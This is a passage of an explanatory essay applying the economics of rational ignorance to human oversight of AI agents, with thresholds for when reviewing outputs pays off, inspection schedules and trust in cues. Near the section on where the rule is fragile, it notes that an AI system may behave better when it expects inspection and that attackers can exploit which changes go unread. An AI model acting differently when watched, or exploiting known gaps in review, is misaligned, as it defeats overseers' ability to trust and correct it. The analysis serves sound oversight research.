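# When is it rational for human overseers to stay ignorant of what AI systems do?

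## What rational ignorance means for people who oversee AI

Rational ignorance is choosing to go without information because getting it takes more time, effort or money than the person expects it to be worth. Economists developed the idea to explain why most voters know little about politics. The same reasoning applies to overseers of AI systems, meaning anyone with the task and the power to check, correct or stop one. They could look at far more than they do, but that would take more time.

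An everyday case is a software developer working with a coding agent, an AI system that writes code, runs commands and opens files on the developer's machine. Many of these agents stop to ask for permission. Anthropic's Claude Code long asked by default before running commands or changing files, as *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. Since August 2026, an automated check has replaced these requests by default on several plans.

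Suppose a developer's AI agent asks for approval forty times in an hour. Clicking "approve" takes a second, but finding out what a request would do can take minutes. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out, but approving it runs whatever code is in that script. At three minutes a check, the developer would spend two hours checking each hour of the agent's work. Most of the requests are probably harmless anyway, so the developer clicks "approve", as users do for 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

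*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use AI agents, describes good-enough supervision as a necessary adaptation to systems that produce too much, too fast. Passi and Singh (2026) observe in *The Oversight Fallacy* that an agent loses much of its practical value if somebody has to review its every action. Still, one of those forty commands might delete data or expose a password. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, treat approving actions and reviewing code as separate checks because an action can do damage that leaves no trace in the finished code.

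### Downs's argument about voters

In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs started from the general rule that an act is worth performing when its marginal return exceeds its marginal cost. Applying this rule to voters gives an argument in three steps.

Even free information takes effort and time to absorb, and a person could spend that time on something else. Downs sets aside what people pick up anyway, from small talk or from the radio while driving, and asks how much more a voter has reason to seek out.

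Knowing more about the parties helps a voter to vote "correctly", but a correct vote changes nothing unless it decides the election, which rarely happens. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that one vote has about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential race. At those odds, a voter who would gain a million dollars from the right result should expect to gain one cent from knowing for certain which result is right. Caring more about the outcome adds little to the value of knowing, because almost any stake is too small to offset those odds.

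So the voter stays uninformed. Downs calls political ignorance "a highly rational response" to life in a large democracy, but he makes exceptions for people who enjoy following politics, expect a very close race, want to sway other people's votes, or lobby the government on a policy that affects them.

A well-informed electorate gets better government, but each citizen benefits whether or not they inform themselves. Each therefore leaves the work to others, and nobody does it. Downs called becoming informed "collectively rational, but individually irrational". Governments usually solve this problem for national defence by forcing everyone to pay a share. Downs thought compulsion would fail for political knowledge, because nobody can easily measure how well informed a citizen is and there is no agreed rule for how informed a citizen should be.

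Two later points about the argument matter for AI. *Knowledge about Ignorance* (Somin, 2006) notes that it can be rational to vote and still irrational to become informed, since voting takes little effort and studying the candidates takes a lot. Clicking to approve an AI's action also takes little effort. An essay in Cato Unbound (2013) objects that long odds can explain a voter's ignorance only if the voter knows that the odds are long. Someone who believes that their vote matters a great deal, and still reads nothing, is ignorant for some other reason. Downs can reply that a rough estimate of the effort and benefit is enough, but the person does need to have one.

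### What carries over to AI

The premise that becoming informed takes effort applies fully to people who oversee AI. An agent's logs may be free to open, but somebody has to understand them, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents generate intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them.

The argument that one vote is unlikely to change the outcome mostly does not apply to people who oversee AI. When a developer alone decides whether to approve a command, refusing stops it from running. The value of knowing what the command does is therefore not reduced by a tiny chance of affecting the outcome, as it is for a voter. If it is rational for the developer not to look, there must be another reason. Perhaps bad commands are very rare, the developer would not recognise one on sight, or the damage would fall on somebody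 else.

A lone reviewer is more like the lobbyist in Downs's article than the voter. Only a few people lobby on any one policy, and Downs argues that they may benefit greatly from information "precisely because they are so few". Reviewers are in the voter's position when several of them check the same output and each can count on the others. Even then, widespread ignorance need not lead to a bad result. In *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?*, Martinelli (2003) constructs an election in which each voter learns almost nothing and the majority still tends to get what serves it, provided that acquiring a little information takes little enough effort.

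The pessimism about remedies applies only partly to AI oversight. A government cannot order its citizens to be well informed, but an employer can make reading an AI's outputs part of someone's job, pay for the hours, and test whether they did it. The objection from Cato Unbound still applies fully. A developer is rationally ignorant only if they have some idea how often the agent goes wrong and decide that checking is not worth it. If they have never considered the question, not checking may still turn out well, but only by luck.

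### Who the overseers are

"Overseer" covers people in very different positions, each of whom could inspect some output or action of an AI system. Inspecting means examining the output or action itself, not just a sign of its quality, such as a passed test.

| Overseer | What they could inspect | What inspecting costs them |
|---|---|---|
| User approving actions | The command, the files it touches, the agent's log | Interruption of their own work |
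| Staff reviewing outputs | The code change, report or decision the AI produced | Working hours and slower delivery |
| Safety or security team | Logs across many users, test results, the rules for when an agent must stop | Specialist staff and computing |
| Board of directors | Samples of outputs and incident records behind management's reports | Meeting time and hired expertise |
| Auditor | Whatever systems and records the client or the law opens to them | Days of work within a fixed fee |
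| Regulator | Company filings, incident reports and, where the law allows, the systems themselves | Scarce technical staff |

The user is in an odd position, because the same person wants the task finished and has to police how the agent finishes it. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this dual role. Having a log to read does not guarantee that the user will catch the agent's mistakes. In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants who had a detailed display of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.

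The difficulty for staff reviewers is volume. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, says that the amount of code AI systems produce quickly exceeds what people can thoroughly review. A safety or security team decides which kinds of action a person should see, and seldom looks at a single action itself. Under the policy OpenAI describes for its coding agent, Codex, everyday low-risk actions go ahead inside a bounded environment, and riskier ones stop for review.

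For overseers outside the AI companies, the main constraint is access. The companies that build the most advanced models disclose little about their testing, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), so verifying safety is largely left to those companies and the evaluators they contract. Outsiders may know nothing about a model because they have no way to find out, whereas rational ignorance requires a choice. Regulators can change this by law, though slowly. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including guarding against trusting them too much. Its obligations for many high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's briefing *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

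These overseers also depend on one another. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that when a user stops checking each step, the checking shifts to other people. Somebody has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, and somebody has to validate the result and repair the damage afterwards. The developer who clicks "approve" is betting, often without thinking about it, that one of these other people has done their part.

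### Bias, inattention and blindness

Several other things look like rational ignorance. In each, an overseer lets a bad output through, but the causes and remedies differ.

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's recommendation. A person accepts it despite evidence against it, or fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists had the image in front of them but gave the suggestion too much weight.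 The boundary between automation bias and rational ignorance is a little blurry here, because ten correct answers in a row are some reason for trust. A rough test is to ask what the person would do if they learned the true error rate. A rationally ignorant person has already taken roughly that rate into account and would carry on, while someone with automation bias would have reason to change course.

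Rational inattention is a matter of degree. In this theory, which goes back to the economist Christopher Sims, a person chooses how precisely to look. *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (2026) sets it out as a trade-off in which the person picks the level of attention that maximises

expected payoff − κ × I

where I measures how much the person learns about the true state of things by looking, and κ (kappa) is the price of attention. Rational ignorance is the extreme case in which the best choice of I is zero. Permission requests offer an example of the middle ground: in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 31.8% said that they check which file a request names and 25.2% that they focus on the command or title. A glance at the file name is a coarse look, and it may be the right one if most of the danger lies in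 the agent touching the wrong files.

Wilful blindness means avoiding knowledge to escape the consequences of having it, especially blame. In the patent case *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held that defendants are wilfully blind if they believe that a fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A wilfully blind overseer would refuse the information even if it were free and took no time to read.

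Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, comes close to isolating this motive, if not the full legal test. Participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans. They could see an AI's risk predictions and, often, an explanation of them, which might reveal that the AI marked borrowers down for their race or sex. About 80% chose to see the predictions but only about 45% chose to see the explanations, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than others to avoid the explanations, by about ten percentage points in one version of the experiment. That gap almost vanished when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. The explanations took just as much effort to read, so effort cannot account for the gap.

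### Rational for whom?

Downs's voter makes the effort to become informed and gets whatever small benefit results. With AI, the effort and the benefit often fall to different people. A reviewer does the checking, while the employer pays the reviewer's wages and suffers any outage caused by a missed error. Customers or strangers may suffer other harm. So whether it is rational to leave an output unread depends on whose interests are considered.

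Suppose an AI has written a code change that has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a serious bug. Reading the change would take half an hour of the reviewer's time, worth $30, and would always reveal the bug if there is one. If the bug gets through, the reviewer will have an unpleasant afternoon that they would pay $200 to avoid, so reading is worth only $2 to them. The company would lose $2,000, so reading is worth $20 to the company, which is still less than $30. But the bug would also leak customers' data, and the total harm to everyone would be $50,000, which makes reading worth $500 to the public. The public therefore has good reason to object if the reviewer and the company act on their own interests and leave the change unread.

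The figures are invented, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the reviewer's side of this from practice. A reviewer who skims a code change is weighing the effort of a closer look against its benefit, and when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review becomes rational even for someone who means to be careful.

Suppose the law makes the company pay for its customers' losses. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) presents the case for liability on the ground that a company that must pay for harm has a financial reason to look for risks before release. In the example, the company's stake rises to $50,000, so it wants the change read, but the reviewer's stake is still $200. Liability has brought the company's interests into line with the public's, but the company now has much more reason than its own staff to want the change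 read.

But a reviewer who expects to take the blame for everything might well check more than the employer, or anyone else, would want. Passi and Singh warn that users of AI agents may become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped.

In theory, companies can also check AI more than is good for society. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that choose how much AI capacity to install and how much to spend on verifying its work. If the firms share no common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would leave society better off. If they do share a risk, verification also makes losses less likely. Moving a little money from AI capacity into verification then raises welfare, even in cases where adding verification without cutting capacity would not. In that model, the problem for the public may be more that a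 firm runs too much AI for the checking it does than that it checks too little.

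## When a check is worth its cost

Whether to inspect an AI's output depends on how often outputs are bad, how likely inspection is to catch a bad one, how much harm an uncaught error would do, and how much time or money the inspection takes. An overseer who can estimate each of these can calculate the error rate above which inspection is worthwhile.

### The checking threshold

Call the error rate p, the catch rate q, the loss from an uncaught error L and the checking cost c. An overseer who approves an output unread expects to lose pL. If they inspect it first, they pay c for certain and still miss a share 1 − q of the bad outputs, so they expect to lose c + p(1 − q)L. Inspecting is cheaper when

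pqL > c

or, rearranged, when p is above c/(qL). That error rate is the checking threshold.

A company might use an AI agent to propose changes to its server settings. A reviewer spends a minute, worth $0.50, reading each change and catches 80% of the bad ones. A bad change that gets through costs the company $5,000 in downtime. The threshold is therefore $0.50/(0.8 × $5,000), or 1 in 8,000, and the company gains from having every change read if the share of bad changes is higher than that.

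A bad change that gets through costs the company $5,000. If the reviewer bears 1% of that loss, through a smaller bonus or an unpleasant week, their L is $50 and their threshold is 1 in 80. Suppose that 1 change in 1,000 is bad and that the reviewer catches four out of five bad changes. Reading 1,000 changes takes $500 of the reviewer's time and on average saves the company $4,000 and the reviewer $40. It is therefore rational for the reviewer to skip the reading, even though the company needs it done. The same is true at any error rate between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 80.

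At this error rate, reading would be worthwhile for the reviewer if the company raised the reviewer's stake from $50 to $625, an eighth of the loss, or if reading cost the reviewer less than 4 cents. The cost might be that low if the company pays for the time and the reviewer has nothing more pressing to do. Economists' models of pay and effort cover how to arrange a higher stake or a lower cost.

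An average error rate can hide large differences between changes. Suppose 50 of the thousand changes touch passwords and 1 in 60 of those is bad, while only 1 in 5,700 of the other 950 is. The overall rate is still 1 in 1,000, but the rate for password changes is above the reviewer's own threshold, so they read those 50 and skip the rest. For $25 of their time, they catch about two-thirds of all the bad changes, against 80% if they had read everything. The company would still like the other 950 read, since 1 in 5,700 is above its threshold of 1 in 8,000, but it would gain much less from that.

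The formula assumes that catching an error prevents the whole loss and that the reviewer never rejects a good change. False alarms can cost as much as reading time. If a reviewer wrongly rejects one good change in 200, and redoing the work costs $100, the average inspection costs about 50 cents more. That doubles the company's threshold to 1 in 4,000.

### Losses that fall on the public

The company's threshold may be too high from the public's point of view. If the downtime also costs its customers $45,000, the total loss is $50,000, and the threshold that counts everyone's losses is 1 in 80,000.

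| Whose loss counts | Loss from one uncaught error | Checking threshold | Benefit of one check if 1 in 1,000 is bad | Benefit of one check if 1 in 20,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | $50 | 1 in 80 | $0.04 | $0.002 |
| Company | $5,000 | 1 in 8,000 | $4 | $0.20 |
| Everyone affected | $50,000 | 1 in 80,000 | $40 | $2 |

At an error rate of 1 in 20,000, a company that counts only its own losses will skip a check that costs 50 cents, even though the check is worth $2 to everyone combined.

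*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models a whole economy around this gap. In the model, a firm hands a task to AI when the AI costs less than a person's wage. Each task also has a verification budget, the most that the firm would pay to be sure of the result. This budget corresponds to pqL, with L limited to the firm's own losses. If verification costs more than the budget, the firm uses the AI anyway. It "rationally accepts unverified risk", and the rest of the economy bears any harm that the firm does not.

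Catalini and colleagues call this harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the output looks finished and passes its tests. One of their examples is code that passes every functional test but brings in a vulnerability through software it depends on. They calculate the size of the problem by multiplying the agents' total work by the share that nobody can affordably verify, and then by how far the agents have drifted from what people intended. If the unverifiable share were 40% and the drift were 10%, the harm would equal 4% of the agents' work.

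Checking costs vary greatly between tasks, mainly because, in the model, some errors take much longer to appear than others. A compiler reveals a mistake in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show, and the person who approved it is answerable all that time. Experience lowers the cost because experts can often foresee how work will turn out. But people gain experience largely by doing routine work, which firms have good reason to automate. So in the model, automation today makes checking more expensive later. If this doubled the cost of reading a server change to $1, the company's threshold would also double.

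A firm could have a second AI do the checking for almost nothing. Catalini and colleagues object that similar systems share blind spots, so the checker tends to accept the errors that the first system makes. They assume that this effect is large but do not measure it. The threshold formula suggests a narrower worry, which is that the company will overestimate the checker. Suppose an AI check costs one cent and catches only 5% of bad changes. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, it saves the company 25 cents per change, so it is well worth buying. But if the company believes it catches 80% and drops the human check, it loses the $3.50 per change that the human check was worth after its cost.

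Liability raises the verification budget and makes more tasks worth verifying. If the company had to pay for its customers' losses, its threshold would fall from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 80,000. Governments could also lower c for everyone by treating verification infrastructure as a public good, a policy Catalini supports in MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026).

### When a quick look is worth nothing

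A reviewer who finds full checks too demanding may glance at each change instead. The glance is useful only if it could affect what they do. If a deadline means that the reviewer will approve the change whatever they find, reading it can't improve that decision, even if reading takes no effort.

Weak evidence has the same problem. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the reviewer with the 1-in-80 threshold approves changes unread. Suppose a glance sometimes turns up a warning sign that is five times as common in bad changes as in good ones. Seeing the sign raises the probability that the change is bad to about 1 in 200, which is still below 1 in 80, so the reviewer approves the change, just as they would have without looking. The sign would have to be about thirteen times as common in bad changes to make a full reading worthwhile.

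The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that a small enough amount of information is worth almost nothing to a person who already prefers one option, because it will not change their mind. So that person should acquire a substantial amount of information or none.

Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023), in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, tested a version of this on 156 students in Guatemala and the United States. Each student had to guess whether a jar was red or blue. Sixty of its 100 balls matched the jar's colour, so each draw was a weak clue. Students got four free draws and could buy up to five more. One group chose whether to buy after all four free draws. If they had seen three balls of one colour and one of the other, buying one or two more gained them nothing, since even two balls of the other colour would only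 tie the count. Another group chose after two free draws, knowing that two more would follow. If their first two balls were the same colour, their evidence was as strong as the first group's, but a single extra ball could break a tie in the final count. The second group bought at least one ball 53.5% of the time in this situation, compared with 34.5% for the first group in theirs.

So people respond to whether a small amount of information could matter. They also bought more information than the theory predicted, and risk aversion could not explain the excess. Other researchers have suggested curiosity and fear of regret as explanations.

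Radner and Stiglitz's result holds only under certain conditions. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (Chade and Schlee, 2002) points out that the original proof allows only a finite number of possible situations and findings, and supplies more general conditions. The result also depends on how one measures the amount of information. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that there are no increasing returns under one natural measure, but there almost always are under another.

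A company with limited reading time can skim every change or read a sample in full. If reviewers spend a tenth of the usual time on every change, they may form only a vague impression of each one and approve them all. Fully reading a random tenth of the changes gives them a tenth of the benefit of reading everything. Skimming does better when a bad line is easy to spot, because even a few seconds may then be enough to decide whether to approve the change.

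### Learning from clean inspections

So far we have assumed that the reviewer knows the error rate. In practice, they start with a guess and revise it as they inspect changes. Statisticians often write such a guess as a Beta distribution, which works like a tally of bad and good items. A reviewer who expects 5% of changes to be bad, without much confidence, might start from Beta(1, 19), as if they had already seen one bad change and nineteen good ones. After n inspections that find no bad changes, their estimate of the error rate is 1/(20 + n).

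At the start, reading a change is worth $2 to the reviewer (5% × 0.8 × $50) and costs 50 cents, so they read. After they read 60 changes and find nothing bad, their estimate of the chance that a change is bad has fallen from 5% to 1.25%. Reading another is then worth only the 50 cents it costs, so they stop. If they had found one bad change along the way, they would have kept reading until the 140th.

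This calculation assumes that every change that passes inspection is good. A reviewer who accounted for missing a fifth of bad changes would need about 75 clean inspections before stopping. A reviewer who also planned ahead would continue a little longer, because finding out early that the agent is unreliable would improve all their later decisions.

Stopping after 60 is reasonable, but it can easily be a mistake. If the true error rate were 1 in 50, reading would still be worthwhile, yet the reviewer would have a 38% chance of finding nothing in 60 inspections. The decision also depends heavily on the starting guess. A colleague who begins by expecting 1% of changes to be bad is already below the threshold of 1 in 80. They have no reason to read for the sake of today's decision, but they can't find out whether 1% was right if they never read.

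Reviewers learn almost nothing from changes they approve unread. If a change later fails, the reviewer finds out only if somebody traces the failure to that change and tells them. Suppose the supplier updates the agent six months later and the error rate rises to 1 in 20. Reading each change would again be worth $2 to the reviewer and $200 to the company. But the reviewer's estimate of the error rate has not moved since the sixtieth inspection, so they keep approving changes unread. At 100 changes a day, they approve about five bad ones daily.

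The company could guard against this by reading two random changes a day, which would cost $1 a day and find a bad one after twelve or thirteen days on average. That is slow when five bad changes a day are getting through, so a company that knows about the update would do better to have its reviewers start reading again immediately.

### How often to look at a running agent

Some agents work for hours without asking for approval, so the overseer has to decide when to check on them. This is an old problem in engineering. *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a procedure for deciding how long a supervisor should wait between readings of a process, when each reading lets them reset the controls. The procedure relies on working out, before taking a reading, how much it is likely to improve the next decision.

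A simplified version takes only a little algebra. Suppose errors start at random at a rate of λ per hour, each one costs ℓ per hour until somebody notices it, and a look costs c. Looking every T hours costs c/T per hour. Errors start, on average, halfway between two looks, so each one runs for T/2 hours, and together they cost λℓT/2 per hour. The total, c/T + λℓT/2, is smallest when

T = √(2c/(λℓ))

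At that interval the company spends as much on looking as it loses to errors that nobody has noticed yet.

Suppose the server agent runs unattended, and an error starts once every 100 hours on average and costs the company $100 an hour until it is noticed. If each check costs 50 cents, the best interval is one hour, at which checks and unnoticed errors each cost 50 cents an hour. A reviewer who bears 1% of the damage has an ℓ of $1 and would rather check every ten hours. That cuts the cost of checking to 5 cents an hour but raises the damage to the company to $5 an hour.

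Because of the square root, a reviewer with a hundredth of the stake waits only ten times as long before looking. The same reviewer read none of the changes when approving them separately at an error rate of 1 in 1,000. They do look here because a running error keeps doing damage until someone looks, so the case for looking grows over time.

Nakagawa's chapter *Inspection Policies* derives this formula for equipment that can fail unnoticed. Standby generators are one of its examples. The formula also has the same form as the classical rule for how much stock to order at a time, with the cost of placing an order in place of the cost of a look. It is an approximation that works well when errors are rare compared with looks. The exact equation is

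e^(λT) − (1 + λT) = λc/ℓ

and it gives the reviewer an interval of 9.84 hours instead of ten.

The formula also assumes that a look always reveals a running error. If each look catches one only 80% of the time, the company should look every 49 minutes instead of every hour. An error that escapes one look is still there at the next, so looking more often makes up for some of the misses. This differs from the decision to read a single change, which a lower catch rate makes less worthwhile.

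When the error rate varies over time, the frequency of checks should vary too. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* treats the number of checks per hour as continuously variable. In the version Nakagawa presents, the best frequency rises with the square root of the current error rate. If an agent is four times as likely to go wrong on the day after an update, its overseer should check twice as often that day.

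People do not follow such schedules exactly. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) had participants predict a randomly varying signal, with a penalty for each sample and each inaccuracy. Like the students with the jars, participants looked more than the theory recommends, because they were consistently reluctant to choose long intervals even when those were best. This may not carry over to reviewers, because they usually have other work waiting and people in an experiment have little else to do.

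### When other work is waiting

While a reviewer reads one change, every other task in the queue waits. Suppose thirty tasks are waiting and each minute of delay costs 15 cents per task. A minute of reading then costs $5 instead of 50 cents, and the company's threshold rises from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 800. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, even the company should let changes through unread.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, work out how large this cost of delay becomes. In their model, AI drafts arrive at random for a single team to review. A reviewer picks up signs of risk from each draft, such as vague citations or a missing calculation, and forms a probability π that it contains an error. They then choose how many hours, r, to spend on it. Each hour costs θ in delay to other work, an escaped error costs K, and κ measures the reviewer's skill at finding errors. The reviewer picks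 r to minimise

θr + Kπe^(−κr)

The second term is the expected loss from an error that survives the reading, and it shrinks as r grows. At the start, reading reduces this loss at a rate of κKπ per hour and costs θ per hour, so the reviewer opens the draft only if π is above θ/(κK). This is another form of the checking threshold, with the cost of delay in the numerator and the product of skill and loss in the denominator.

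In this model, even a brief look has some value because the reviewer catches the easiest errors in the first few minutes. The reviewer skips a draft only because that time is more useful elsewhere.

The cost of delay depends on the queue, which depends on how long reviewers spend reading and how many escaped errors come back as repairs. Bartolucci and Vivo solve for a value of θ consistent with these dependencies. In their worked case, risky drafts become more common while everything else about the team stays the same, and the threshold rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. Reviewers would previously have spent about half an hour on a draft with a 30% chance of containing an error, but now they don't read it. They read less of what looks risky because so much of it arrives at once, not because they are lazy or too trusting. The parameters are illustrative rather than drawn from a real team, so the direction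 of the effect matters more than its size.

Letting more drafts through does not always shorten waits, because missed errors come back as repair work. In another of their examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour of review, but 15% of drafts come back later for long repairs. The average time per task falls from 60 minutes to 51. Even so, when fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, the average wait is longer than if people did all the work by hand, because a few long repairs delay every task behind them.

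Raising the threshold is the right response for a team of fixed size, which the model assumes, but a company can also hire another reviewer or have the agent propose fewer changes. If it regularly has thirty tasks waiting and skips checks worth $4 for a minute's work, it probably has too few reviewers. It may not notice the shortage, though. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that AI work looks cheaper than it is when customers or another department have to deal with the errors the team misses, because those repairs never enter the team's own queue.

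### Where the rule is fragile

The rule multiplies the probability of an error by the loss it would cause, and for rare catastrophes nobody knows either number well. If a bad change could do $1 billion of damage, the threshold for a 50-cent check that catches 80% of errors is an error rate of 1 in 1.6 billion. No feasible number of clean inspections could show that the true rate is lower than that, so the overseer has to rely on some other argument, such as one about what the agent has permission to do. The rule also treats frequent small losses as equivalent to a remote chance of ruin with the same average cost, which few organisations would accept. Liability also works less well for catastrophes, since a company cannot lose more than it has. A company with $100 million in assets would have a threshold ten times higher than the public's even if the law made it liable for the full billion.

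For ordinary losses, an overseer can decide whether to make a single check without knowing the error rate. The decision depends only on the average of the rates the overseer considers possible, weighted by how likely each one is. But this average can rest on very little evidence. The reviewer who stopped after 60 clean inspections estimated the rate at 1 in 80 and still put a 5% chance on the true rate being above 1 in 27.

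For cases where nobody knows the probability of failure, Keller also offers a more cautious approach, choosing the schedule that does best in the worst case. For a single check, this means comparing the threshold with the highest error rate that the overseer cannot rule out. To be 95% sure that the rate was below 1 in 80, the reviewer would need about 220 clean inspections instead of 60. The extra reading would cost $80 of their time, which is a lot for someone with $50 at stake in each error but very little for a company that stands to lose $5,000.

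The rule also assumes that the error rate is the same whether or not anyone checks. An attacker who learns which changes go unread can make a harmful one look just safe enough to fall below the threshold. Bartolucci and Vivo leave such attackers out of their model but suggest making some checks random to deal with them. An AI system that behaves better when it expects an inspection causes a related problem, because its error rate is lower under inspection than otherwise.

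## Judging by cues instead of inspecting

A reviewer who can't read every change can sort them by a cue, an easily checked sign of quality used in place of inspection. The reviewer who read only the changes that touched passwords was already doing this. A cue helps the reviewer judge whether a change is more or less likely than average to be bad, which may be enough to decide whether to read it, even though the cue doesn't reveal what the change does.

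### What a warning is worth

Suppose 1 in 100 server changes is bad and the company installs a warning system that flags 90% of bad changes and 5% of good ones. Out of 10,000 changes, the system flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so about 15% of flagged changes are bad. Of the 9,415 changes it doesn't flag, 10 are bad, or about 0.1%.

Bayes' rule gives the same result through odds:

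odds after the cue = odds before × (how often bad items show the cue ÷ how often good items show it)

The odds that a change is bad start at 1 to 99. A flag appears on 90% of bad changes and 5% of good ones, so seeing one multiplies the odds by 18, to 18 to 99. Seeing no flag multiplies the starting odds by 10% ÷ 95%, which lowers them to about 1 to 940. A cue that is equally common on good and bad changes leaves the odds unchanged, so it gives the overseer no information even if it feels reassuring.

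Whether an overseer can now inspect only the flagged changes depends on their checking threshold.

| Whose loss counts | Checking threshold | Read flagged changes (1 in 6.5 bad)? | Read unflagged changes (1 in 940 bad)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 1 in 80 | Yes | No |
| Company | 1 in 8,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Company with thirty tasks waiting | 1 in 800 | Yes | No |
| Everyone affected | 1 in 80,000 | Yes | Yes |

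Without the warning system, the reviewer would read nothing, because only 1 in 100 changes is bad and their threshold for reading is 1 in 80. With it, they read 585 changes and catch 72 bad ones. The company gains a great deal from this, but it would still want the other 9,415 read, because that would cost about $4,700 and catch eight more bad changes, saving $40,000. Stopping at the flagged changes makes sense for the company only if there is a backlog.

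The system would have to catch about 98.8% of bad changes for the company to ignore unflagged changes at normal times, and 99.9% to satisfy everyone affected. A more reliable agent would also help. If only 1 in 1,000 of its changes were bad, about 1 in 9,500 unflagged changes would be bad. The company could then leave unflagged changes unread, though the public would still want them checked.

These calculations require knowing how often the system misses errors, which is hard to measure when errors are rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of 1,000 outputs, 20 of them defective. A representative sample of 100 contains two defects, so missing one lowers the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points.

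A reviewer who reads only flagged changes never sees the bad changes that the system misses. Suppose an update to the agent introduces new kinds of error and the system's catch rate falls from 90% to 30%. The number of flagged changes falls only from 585 to 525. The reviewer now finds 24 bad changes instead of 72 and may conclude that the agent has improved, even though the number of bad changes that go through unread has risen from 10 to 70.

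### Voters who knew where the insurers stood

Voters rely on cues too, and political scientists have measured how well cues serve them. In 1988, Californians voted on five competing measures to reform car insurance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nader's Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored*, the insurance industry sponsored two, trial lawyers a third and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader a fourth. An assemblyman and an insurance executive were behind the fifth. The measures were complicated, and some of the insurers' campaign money went to groups that looked pro-consumer.

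In a survey for *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) asked people who had just voted which measures would introduce each of four policies, such as no-fault insurance or discounts for good drivers, and whether they knew the insurance industry's position on the measures. Lupia then compared well-informed voters who knew the industry's position with two groups of poorly informed voters, those who knew it and those who did not.

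On all five ballot measures, support among poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position was within 2.5 percentage points of support among well-informed voters. Among poorly informed voters who did not know the industry's position, the gap was 8 points on one measure and between 18 and 49 points on the others. The 49-point gap was on Nader's measure, where the gap for those who knew the industry's position was less than one point.

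The scoring exaggerated this result. Voters earned points for leaving wrong options blank, so somebody who skipped a question could count as well informed. If only ticked options count and wrong ticks lose points, the gap is 3 to 8 points for poorly informed voters with the cue and 11 to 36 points for those without it. The cue still helps a lot, but it no longer fully makes up for what the voters didn't know.

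A cue can also help people vote like the well-informed without helping them vote for what they want. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, interviewed 1,002 San Diego voters in 2008 about a measure that would have made utilities generate half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. They asked early in the interview whether people wanted more renewable energy even at higher prices, and several minutes later how they had voted. About 26% had voted against their stated preference. As in Lupia's study, people who knew that the utilities opposed the measure voted much like people who knew the facts about it. But neither group matched its votes to its preferences any better than people who knew neither the facts nor the utilities' position.

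Some supporters of renewable energy may have thought this measure was badly designed, in which case their votes were not mistakes. Still, the result is a reason for caution when evaluating cues for AI outputs. If a reviewer who uses a cue approves the same changes as a reviewer who reads everything, the cue may be excellent, or both reviewers may be missing the same errors. Finding out which is true requires testing the reviewers on changes whose quality somebody has established independently.

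### When a source deserves trust

Lupia (1991), in *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, used a model to show that a poorly informed electorate reliably gets what an informed majority would want only if voters can take cues from enough credible participants. Without certain kinds of information, rational voters can even bring about the outcome they like least.

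Lupia and the political scientist Mathew McCubbins later worked out what makes a source credible. *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia, 2004) sets out their model, in which a speaker tells a listener that one option is better or worse than another. The listener doesn't know whether the speaker is well informed or wants the same outcome, and the speaker can lie. If nothing else keeps the speaker honest, the listener is persuaded only if he believes that they probably have common interests and that the speaker may know something useful.

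A speaker who knows the truth tells it if they share the listener's interests and lies if their interests are opposed. Such a speaker's statement is therefore true with probability c, the chance that their interests agree, and the listener should follow the advice only if c is above one half.

Three outside conditions can make up for doubtful interests:

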